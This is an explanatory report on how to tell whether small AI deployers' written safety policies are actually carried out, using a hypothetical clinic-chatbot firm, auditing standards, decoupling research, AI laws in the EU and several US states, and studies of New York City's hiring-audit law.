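# Detecting Paper-Only Safety Policies Among Small AI Deployers

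## What is a paper-only safety policy?

A paper-only safety policy is a written policy whose stated controls against harm do not operate in practice. The cause may be deceit, neglect or lack of means. Factories and hospitals had manuals that did not match what their staff did long before artificial intelligence (AI). The problem now arises among small organisations that buy access to an AI model from a large company, build a product on it, and then have to tell customers or regulators how they keep that product safe. A small firm can write a safety policy in an afternoon, but carrying it out takes staff time every week, and an outsider who receives only the document cannot easily tell whether anyone is doing the work.

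An invented firm will serve as the running example. Twelve people sell medical clinics an intake chatbot, a program that asks patients about their symptoms and history before an appointment. They built it on a purchased model. Their safety policy, which they send to any clinic that asks, contains three claims:

- Staff review every flagged conversation within one working day.
- The firm tests every prompt or model change on a fixed safety set before release.
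- The chatbot never gives dosage advice.

A flagged conversation is one that software has marked as possibly unsafe. The prompt is the firm's standing written instructions to the model. The safety set is a fixed list of test questions with agreed acceptable answers.

### Basic terms

A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, usually built on someone else's model, in its own product, service or decisions. The twelve-person firm is a deployer, and so is a clinic that puts the chatbot on its website. A *model provider* is a company that makes the model and sells or releases it to deployers, as OpenAI does when it charges a software firm for access to its GPT models.

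The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report does. Under the Act's definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The chatbot firm would therefore be a provider under the Act (a "downstream provider", because it integrates another company's model), and only the clinics would be deployers. The European Union's July 2026 regulation amending the Act still treats the two roles as separate. This report's use of "deployer" does not determine which legal duties a firm has.

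A *policy* is a written statement of what an organisation expects to happen. *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, distinguishes policies, where managers record what they expect, from procedures, where they record the specific actions that carry it out. For example, a policy might require staff to review every flagged conversation within one working day, and the procedure might be for the support lead to open the review queue at nine each morning. A *control* is an action or technical restriction meant to prevent or catch a particular harm, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing a drug name next to a number of milligrams.

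Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets out both tests in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would work if people carried it out as described. For example, same-day review is well designed if the flags pick out the dangerous conversations and the reviewer can reach the patient. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people carried out the control as described over a stated period. The review control operated effectively from January to June if staff read the flagged conversations on time throughout that period. The PCAOB also requires whoever performs the control to have the necessary authority and competence. A salesperson who clicks "reviewed" on a medical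 conversation he cannot judge has not operated the control, even if the log records the review as complete.

*Self-attestation* is an organisation's formal statement that it complies, made without an outside check, as when the firm's founder signs a clinic's purchasing questionnaire to confirm that the reviews happen. The practice is legitimate. According to GAO, US law requires the head of every executive agency to prepare a yearly statement on whether the agency's accounting and administrative controls comply. But outside auditors, and often an inspector general, also examine federal agencies, whereas the chatbot firm may have neither.

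### Writing and doing

Whether a control is on paper and whether anyone practises it are independent facts, which gives four combinations.

| | Practised | Not practised |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Documented control: the policy describes daily review, and staff do it | Paper-only policy: the policy describes daily review, and nobody opens the queue |
| Unwritten | Undocumented practice: two employees read every flagged conversation each morning and have never written the habit down | No control: nobody reads flagged conversations, and the firm does not claim otherwise |

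The table applies to individual controls, because one firm can review conversations faithfully, never run its safety tests, and have a sensible but undocumented habit of phoning worried patients.

A checker can err by passing a firm that has good documents but no controls, or by failing a small firm that works safely but writes little down. Someone who reads only the documents can make either error, because patients' safety depends on the firm's practice (the table's columns) and the documents show only its paperwork (the rows). Passing a firm with no controls may increase the risk, since a reassured clinic may drop precautions of its own. If a careful firm is failed, its cheapest remedy is to buy a template, which improves its documents without changing its practice.

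Professional auditors make some allowance for size. The PCAOB accepts that a smaller company may document its controls less formally, and that an auditor may then rely on questioning staff combined with observation, informal records or repeating the control. These companies' financial reporting still warrants a full audit, however, so applying the allowance to a twelve-person organisation would extend it well beyond its intended use. GAO also lets the amount of documentation vary with an organisation's size, but still requires some. Without documentation, a habit can disappear when the two employees who keep it leave, and a checker has no description to compare with what staff did.

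### Three gaps

A safety policy is paper-only if it describes a control that the firm never put in place or has let lapse. For example, a firm may write that staff review flagged conversations but never give anyone the job. Or one employee may do the reviews for four months and then move to sales, with nobody taking over. A policy can also leave patients unprotected without being paper-only, if the control operates as described but does little to reduce harm. This happens when staff review the flagged conversations, but the software flags swearing and misses dangerous conversations about insulin because they are polite.

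Government auditors use a similar division. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* illustrates failed implementation with an agency that has a cost-estimating policy but never communicates it to the offices that should apply it. In its example of failed operation, the agency has the policy but lacks staff trained to do the analysis. A control has a design deficiency if it would miss its objective even when run as designed. These categories don't match the three gaps exactly, because GAO also counts a missing control as a design deficiency and because managers set the objective themselves. If the chatbot firm's stated objective is to review flagged conversations promptly, it can meet that objective even though its system flags the wrong conversations. A checker who cares about patients therefore has to ask about the harm as well as the objective.

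In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its chart of offices and the goals and policies that link them, from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations adopt such structures because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure, let staff sort out the work informally, and inspect it as little as possible. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*, now the usual name for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. One of their examples was hospitals, which treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

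Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. *Policy-practice decoupling* is the familiar kind, in which people do not carry out the policy, whether because a control never started or because it lapsed. In *means-ends decoupling*, people carry out the policy faithfully but the activity does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell reviewed earlier research and argued that means-ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential, with organisations growing more complex, reforming themselves perpetually and diverting resources from their core goals. The diversion would affect a firm of twelve most, since it has very few staff hours to lose to useless flags.

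Their argument starts from growing pressure on organisations to be accountable and to align practice with policy. That pressure is weak where nobody checks a small AI deployer, so there is less reason to expect the older gap between policy and practice to have closed. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, added that means-ends decoupling prevails where practices, causes and results are hard to understand and chart. Chatbot safety looks like such a field, because the firm can count its reviews in seconds but has no simple way to count the patients they protected.

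Small organisations also produce a gap between policy and practice, even though in a twelve-person firm the person who wrote the policy may sit beside the person who should be doing the reviews. Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical, and much of it concerns schools, hospitals and agencies with units that can be kept apart. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco, about half with annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and 80 leaders discussed theirs in enough detail for it to be classified. In 24 of the 80 cases (30%), the plan existed but did not alter daily work. Some leaders could not find the document. In 49 cases (61%), planning had become part of the routine, though its link to the charity's mission could still be loose.

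Even an organisation without separate departments can have a plan that nobody follows, and this is true of safety policies too. But the 30% figure should not be applied to safety policies, because a strategic plan is not a safety control, the figure depends on what leaders chose to tell an interviewer, and charities with plans were larger and had more paid staff than those without.

### Intent

A gap between a firm's safety policy and its practice can exist without anyone intending it. An empty review log looks the same whether the founder never intended to hire a reviewer, the reviewer left in March and nobody noticed, or the firm ran out of money. The patient is equally exposed in each case. Records and tests can establish the gap, but intent depends on what particular people knew and when, which is harder to find out. Intent matters mainly for deciding what should happen next. A firm that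 lied may deserve a penalty, while one that could not afford a reviewer may need to find a cheaper control or withdraw the claim.

Research on decoupling gives good reason not to assume deceit. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. They matched companies of similar size in the same industry that differed in how far they carried out their social-responsibility policies. Some managers were faking it, which happened where outsiders knew much less than managers about the company's practices. Others were muddling through, with outsiders wanting incompatible things, managers disagreeing about how to respond, and local units acting independently. A twelve-person firm has no regional units, so muddling through will look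 different there. The condition for faking it applies more readily to small firms, because a clinic that buys a chatbot sees almost nothing of the seller's internal work.

In a small organisation, the more likely innocent explanation is a lack of resources. The leader of an infertility support group told Bromley and colleagues that her charity had made ambitious plans and then realised it could not afford to hire people to carry them out. In another charity, nobody followed up on the plan, and the researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence and good faith that sustain a decoupled organisation are "in no way fraudulent", since staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. The audience for a policy also sometimes expects only a document. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* theorises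 that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show.

A founder who starts out acting in good faith may not continue to. For example, a founder who discovers in June that the reviews stopped in March, but still sends the unchanged policy to another clinic in July, has moved from neglect towards deceit.

### Three claims, three kinds of proof

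The clinic-chatbot firm's review claim concerns a recurring process. If the software flags forty conversations a week, the control should have operated about a thousand times in half a year. Auditors call that complete set of occasions the *population* and draw a sample from it. To prove the claim, the firm would need a full list of flags, exported from the system itself, matched with the time at which a named person reviewed each sampled conversation. Asking the staff is not enough, because the PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of test and does not accept it alone as evidence that a control is effective. An occasional late review, which auditors call an *exception*, does not necessarily disprove the claim, because the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations.

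The testing claim concerns rare events. The firm may change its prompt or switch models only six times a year, so a checker can examine every change instead of sampling. The hard part is finding them all, because six test reports prove little if the firm made nine changes. She needs a list of changes from another source, such as the prompt's version history or the model names in the firm's usage records. She also needs the dates of tests and releases, since a test run after release does not satisfy the claim. If the firm changed nothing during the period, she can judge the control's design but has no evidence of how it operates.

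The dosage claim describes how the chatbot behaves. It doesn't name the control meant to produce that behaviour, which might be an instruction in the prompt or a filter on replies. Checking the claim requires questioning the chatbot or reading what it has told patients, because staff records can't show whether the claim is true. A single reply telling a patient to take two tablets would disprove "never". No number of clean replies can prove the claim. If a tester asks the chatbot 300 representative questions and gets no dosage advice, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 5,000 such questions a month would give dosage advice about fifty times. This is the only claim that a clinic can test without the firm's help, through the same chat window its patients use. To check the review and testing claims, it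 needs records that the firm holds.

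## What must small AI deployers write down, and what must they prove?

Laws and contracts determine whether the chatbot firm has to keep records of its reviews and tests, and whether anyone can demand them. They make four kinds of demand on a small deployer:

- Keep a document, such as a log or a risk assessment, in case someone asks for it.
- Publish a document or notice, such as a line telling patients that they are talking to software.
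- Attest to compliance, usually by signing a statement or answering a questionnaire.
- Submit to a test, in which an outsider examines the records, the staff's work or the AI system.

A firm can meet the first three demands without operating any control, unless they require a record that only a working control produces. For example, it is hard to invent six months of timed review entries that match the system's own list of flags.

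| Source of the demand | Keep | Publish or disclose | Attest | Submit to a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | System logs; for some deployers, an impact assessment | Notices to workers and affected people | No general duty | Inspection by national authorities |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Compliance records | Notice before use; explanation after an adverse decision | No general duty | Only in an investigation |
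| Texas (in force) | No general duty | Notice to patients | Statement that a violation is cured | Only in an investigation |
| California privacy rules (partly in force) | Risk assessment | Notice before use | Executive's statement under penalty of perjury | Audit by the privacy agency |
| Model provider's usage policy | Varies | Notice that users are talking to AI | Acceptance of the terms | Monitoring of model use |
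| Customer's questionnaire | Supporting documents | None | Signed answers | Only if the contract allows it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Policies, assessments and audit results | None | None | Certification audit |

Routine outside testing is rare for small deployers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But an audit of a model provider would not show whether a twelve-person company using its model reads flagged conversations.

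### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage (Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A chatbot that only collects a patient's history before an appointment may fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The article does not require a written safety policy, so a deployer with good oversight and little paperwork might comply. A deployer without a competent overseer would be in breach even if it had an excellent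 policy. The logs would only partly help a checker, since they record what the software did and may not show whether a person looked at it.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they mainly buy time. That is a fair description for deployers of high-risk systems, because the amendment did not change the duties in Article 26.

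Two lighter duties already apply to systems that are not high-risk. Under Article 50, a company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone can check that by opening the chat window. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning an understanding of the systems they use. Since July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. The European Union said the stricter duty burdened companies, particularly smaller ones. The old standard was vague, but it gave checkers a reason to ask what staff knew, whereas an attendance list for a short course may be enough to meet the new one.

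Article 27 is closer to a pure documentation duty. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of Annex III systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most other private deployers are exempt. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of any assessment they have already done under data protection law, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. Both changes should save a small organisation work, but they also make it easier to complete the form without thinking about the system. Because the assessment comes before first use, it cannot show that the planned oversight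 it describes took place.

The Act's relief for small firms mostly helps providers. Small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and those without partner or linked companies may simplify parts of their quality management. The amendment extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which Steptoe, a law firm, describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and with turnover or a balance sheet below set limits. The chatbot firm counts as a provider under the Act, so it could use the relief if its product were high-risk. The relief does not cover the clinics, which are deployers, and Article 26 has no exemption based on size.

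National authorities would do the checking, since deployers that build on another company's model stay under their supervision. The AI Office gained wide powers in 2026 to enter premises, copy records, question staff and order access to AI systems, but it mainly supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and those in very large online platforms. Under the EU's general product-surveillance rules, national authorities can also demand documents, inspect premises, and obtain products under a cover identity to examine them. For a chatbot, that might mean posing as a customer.

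Breaches of Articles 26 and 50 can lead to fines, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. INNOQ's plain-language summary, also titled *Article 99*, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* confirms that small firms face whichever cap is lower. A firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €30,000 for failing to oversee the system and €10,000 for misleading the authority about it, so a dishonest founder who expects only these fines has little reason to admit a lapse.

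### Colorado

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in 2024, but it never took effect. Its start date slipped from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The replacement drops the duty to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

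The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. It has no size threshold. Deployers must notify people before using such technology, which they can do with a prominent link or posting. After an adverse decision, they have thirty days to explain the technology's role, and the person can then ask for human review.

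The law defines that review strictly. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. They must also consider the primary evidence without deferring to that output. But deployers only have to offer the review on request and as far as it is "commercially reasonable", which may excuse many firms with few staff.

Deployers must also keep, for three years, whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The law gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples. Someone checking the chatbot firm's testing claim would want these records because they show how many releases needed a test. However, the law does not require safety tests before release, so a firm could keep a complete changelog and have no test records without breaking the law.

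A written policy can help exempt a chatbot from Colorado's law. The exemption covers a chatbot that informs people or answers their questions, if it meets two conditions. Nobody may market, configure or intend it for use in a covered decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit that use. The exemption does not require anyone to enforce the policy. The first condition still depends on facts, so a firm that sells its chatbot for screening job applicants cannot qualify by forbidding the practice in its terms, but a firm that merely ignores customers who misuse the product might qualify.

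The invented firm would probably be exempt for a different reason. The Colorado law largely exempts health-care providers that operate from a location in the state and are covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It also largely exempts contractors for the services they perform for those providers. The clinics would have to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except where they use AI in hiring or to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

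Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a deployer sixty days to fix a curable violation before suing, unless the deployer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law does not list the documents the attorney general may demand. The power to demand them comes from Colorado's general consumer protection statute, which allows subpoenas.

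The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would need two-fifths of a full-time position. With that staffing, routine visits to small deployers are unlikely. A firm that has let a control lapse can reasonably expect either to hear nothing or to get a warning and two months to restart the control.

### Texas and California

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm, and requires health-care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. The law has no size threshold and doesn't require private deployers to keep a safety policy.

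A small firm would probably first encounter the law through a complaint. The Texas attorney general may then demand descriptions of the system's purpose, data and outputs, the measures used to evaluate it, its known limitations, and the deployer's monitoring and safeguards. A paper-only firm can supply much of this because it is only description, but the attorney general may also ask for other relevant documents. To cure a violation, the firm has sixty days to send a written statement with supporting documents and make any necessary changes to its internal policies. Each curable violation that the firm does not fix carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, as does a breach of its written statement. A violation that cannot be cured carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

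In September 2025, California's privacy agency completed the state's main rules on automated decisions. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. These are generally businesses that have annual revenue above $26.625 million, that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or that earn half of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Most twelve-person firms fall below all three thresholds. The law also largely excludes patient information that medical privacy laws protect.

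From 1 January 2027, covered businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions must give notice, answer requests for information and usually offer an opt-out. They must also assess the privacy risks, and from April 2028 an executive must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business did so. The agency can require a business to hand over the full assessment within thirty days and can carry out unannounced audits. Fines reach $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional. A small supplier may still be affected indirectly, because it has to cooperate when a covered customer assesses its product.

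Since October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers with as few as five employees to keep data from automated hiring and personnel systems for four years. These rules would cover the chatbot firm if it used AI to screen applicants for its own jobs in California. New York City's Local Law 144 goes further, requiring an independent bias audit of hiring tools and a published summary.

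### Model providers and customers

A small deployer may face requirements from its model provider before it faces legal ones. Providers attach usage policies to their products, and some of these policies require particular controls. For consumer-facing uses in areas such as health care, law and finance, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the AI's output before it reaches the consumer. It also requires the deployer to disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

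If the intake chatbot gave patients medical guidance, Anthropic's rule would be stricter than the firm's own policy. Staff review flagged conversations within one working day, after the patient has read the reply, so they could follow the firm's policy perfectly and still break Anthropic's rule. The founder might avoid this problem by limiting the chatbot to collecting information, but the firm would then need a working filter to keep its promise that the chatbot never gives dosage advice.

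A provider can monitor requests that pass through its service, subject to its privacy commitments, and can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Losing access could hurt a firm built on one model more than a fine would. But the provider usually cannot see whether a nurse approved a reply, because approval happens inside the deployer's own software. If the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the provider may see nothing. The human-review duty therefore depends largely on the deployer's acceptance of the terms, which is a form of self-attestation.

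Customers rely heavily on attestation too. Before a clinic or hospital buys software, it may send the seller a security questionnaire with dozens or hundreds of questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used one, in which cloud companies answer yes, no or not applicable and can explain their answers. A founder who has written a review policy but hasn't looked at the queue in months could still answer "yes" to "Do you review flagged conversations?" The answer still has some value, because a false one can support a claim for breach of contract or deception. Some buyers also ask for an auditor's report or reserve the right to inspect records, though a small clinic may have nobody with the time or knowledge to inspect them.

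### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

Some customers accept or request certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to manage its AI. Organisations of any size can seek certification.

The standard requires an AI policy, a risk assessment and an assessment of how the system may affect people. The organisation must compare its controls with a reference list of 38, and record which it has adopted and why it left out the others. It must also keep evidence that processes ran as planned, audit itself at planned intervals, have its managers review the results, and correct failures. A twelve-person firm may find the internal audit awkward, because auditors should not judge their own work and the person who understands the review queue is probably the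 one who runs it.

Certification normally has two stages. The certifier first examines the documents and the organisation's readiness, then uses interviews and samples of records to check that staff follow the system in practice. Shorter surveillance audits follow each year, with a full renewal after three. Certification is the only private demand described here under which an outsider normally checks practice, so a certificate is better evidence than a completed questionnaire. A buyer still needs to read the certificate's scope, because the organisation chooses which activities it covers. The standard also sets no acceptable failure rate for the AI, so a firm whose chatbot gave dosage advice could remain certified if it recorded the failure and dealt with it properly.

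### Do framework defences reward documents?

Under Texas House Bill 149, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. A firm can rely on an internal review only if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, or with a comparable framework.

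Critics can argue that such defences reward paperwork. NIST's framework is voluntary, nobody issues official certificates for it, and the word "substantially" is open to dispute. A firm can buy a template that matches each part of the framework with a paragraph of policy. If a court or attorney general lacks the expertise to look further, well-organised documents may pass for compliance. Small firms would then have a reason to spend their few spare hours on those documents instead of the review queue.

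As these laws are written, a paper-only policy does not qualify a firm for a defence. Texas requires the firm to comply with the framework and to have found the violation itself, which is difficult if nobody reviews anything. Ohio's 2018 defence for companies sued over data breaches is even more explicit, since it requires a company to create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme.

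That reply is legally correct, but it matters only once somebody tests the firm's compliance. In Texas this would happen after a complaint, an investigation and a sixty-day chance to fix any violation, and few small deployers are likely to get that far. Until then, a founder can tell customers that the firm "follows NIST" without any official check. The defence probably does little harm in court but somewhat more in sales, because the same documents reassure buyers who cannot check whether the firm follows them.

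Lawmakers can specify in the rule itself how compliance will be judged. Under California's employment regulations, anti-bias testing is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, as are its quality, recency, scope and results, and the employer's response to those results. An old test report that nobody acted on would therefore carry little weight. Colorado's 2024 law had a defence that referred to both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but its replacement has none. The Colorado General Assembly also specified that complying with the new law does not excuse a breach of any other law.

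## How closely do AI deployers' documents match their practice?

Few researchers have been able to compare an AI deployer's documents with its daily work. Apart from simulated deployments, the direct evidence comes mainly from studies of a New York City hiring law, surveys of hospitals and businesses, and one study inside a startup. Many of the organisations studied are far larger than the twelve-person chatbot firm.

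### What Local Law 144 demands

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on a website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

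In a bias audit, the auditor calculates the selection rate, or the share of applicants the tool passes, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of passing or failing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

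US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule). Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool produced a ratio of 0.3 could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose the chatbot firm hires a support worker in New York and uses software to rank the applicants' CVs. The firm needs an audit if the ranking counts for more than the interview, but not if the founder decides that the two count equally, and applicants can't check how the founder weighed them.

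### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers the law covered, so they reject the conclusion that 95% of them were breaking it. They call this problem *null compliance*, where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call this a breach without the information needed to decide whether the rule applies. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, which may or may not be complying. The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The answers in the right-hand column below come from applying the law's requirements to each one.

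| Possible reason for finding nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses an in-scope tool in the meantime |
| It had an audit done and chose not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
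| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the law requires a conspicuous place |

The study therefore shows how often employers visibly complied, but not how often they broke the law. It also cannot show whether the employers that posted audits are typical. An employer with bad results has a reason to keep them private, since a published audit could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, 96% were above 0.8. This may be because the tools treat groups fairly evenly or because employers with worse figures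 did not publish.

The same difficulty will arise under other laws that let a deployer judge whether it is covered. Colorado's new law, for example, exempts some chatbots based partly on how their makers market them and intend them to be used, so a missing notice may not prove a breach there either. The difficulty matters less for a voluntary safety policy. The chatbot firm chose to make its review claim, so the claim clearly applies to it. If the firm can't produce any review records, that counts against it in a way that a missing bias audit does not count against an employer.

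### What the published audits left out

An employer that posts an audit has at least paid someone to do the calculation. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined how much the results reveal. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and employers post the reports in different places on their websites.

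They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, often with some automation. The contrast suggests that many large employers either stayed outside the law's scope or ignored it, but it can't show how many did each. Tracking software that only stores CVs, for example, would not need an audit.

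In many of the audits, the employer did not know every applicant's sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool passed 10 of them. If those 40 were 20 men, 10 of whom passed, and 20 women, none of whom did, the true pass rates would be 60 in 120 for men and 42 in 120 for women, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. This example assumes an unfavourable split, but Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often fall short of the four-fifths rule once the missing people were taken into account.

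Other audits did not make clear how the auditor had combined the data, and a figure pooled across many jobs can hide a poor result in one of them. Some relied on test data, which did not come from the tool's use on real candidates, in ways the researchers considered a problem. The required measures also sometimes had little to do with how employers use the tools. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers learns little from the share of each group above the median, since two groups can match at the median and differ sharply at the top. The law also does not require auditors to look at age, disability or pregnancy.

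Employers and auditors also tended to replace an old audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the previous year's version. The researchers dropped one report from their dataset because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. Anyone checking whether a yearly control has operated every year needs the old reports as evidence.

These audits are closer to means-ends decoupling than to paper-only compliance. Someone has usually done the work the law requires, but a job applicant who reads an audit may learn that the employer met a legal requirement and still not know whether the tool is fair.

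### The audit of the enforcing agency

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work on the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement system ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). To find out why there were so few, state auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. In 75% of the test calls, the complaint never reached the department. The auditors made only twelve calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly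 broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors who reviewed the same material found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies, all of which had published audits, from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods they used, and how companies had posted the results.

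The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the number of companies at fault among the 32 may be fewer than 17. The figures also don't apply to employers in general, because every company in the group had already published something, and a department looking for the worst offenders would probably start with those that had not. The comparison does show that two groups of officials read the same documents and reached very different results. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither when it decided whether a company had complied. A checker who reads a small deployer's safety policy without a procedure or technical help could easily do as badly.

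The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received a significant number of complaints. In its response to the audit, the department maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because the helpline loses most complaints and applicants often cannot know that software scored them.

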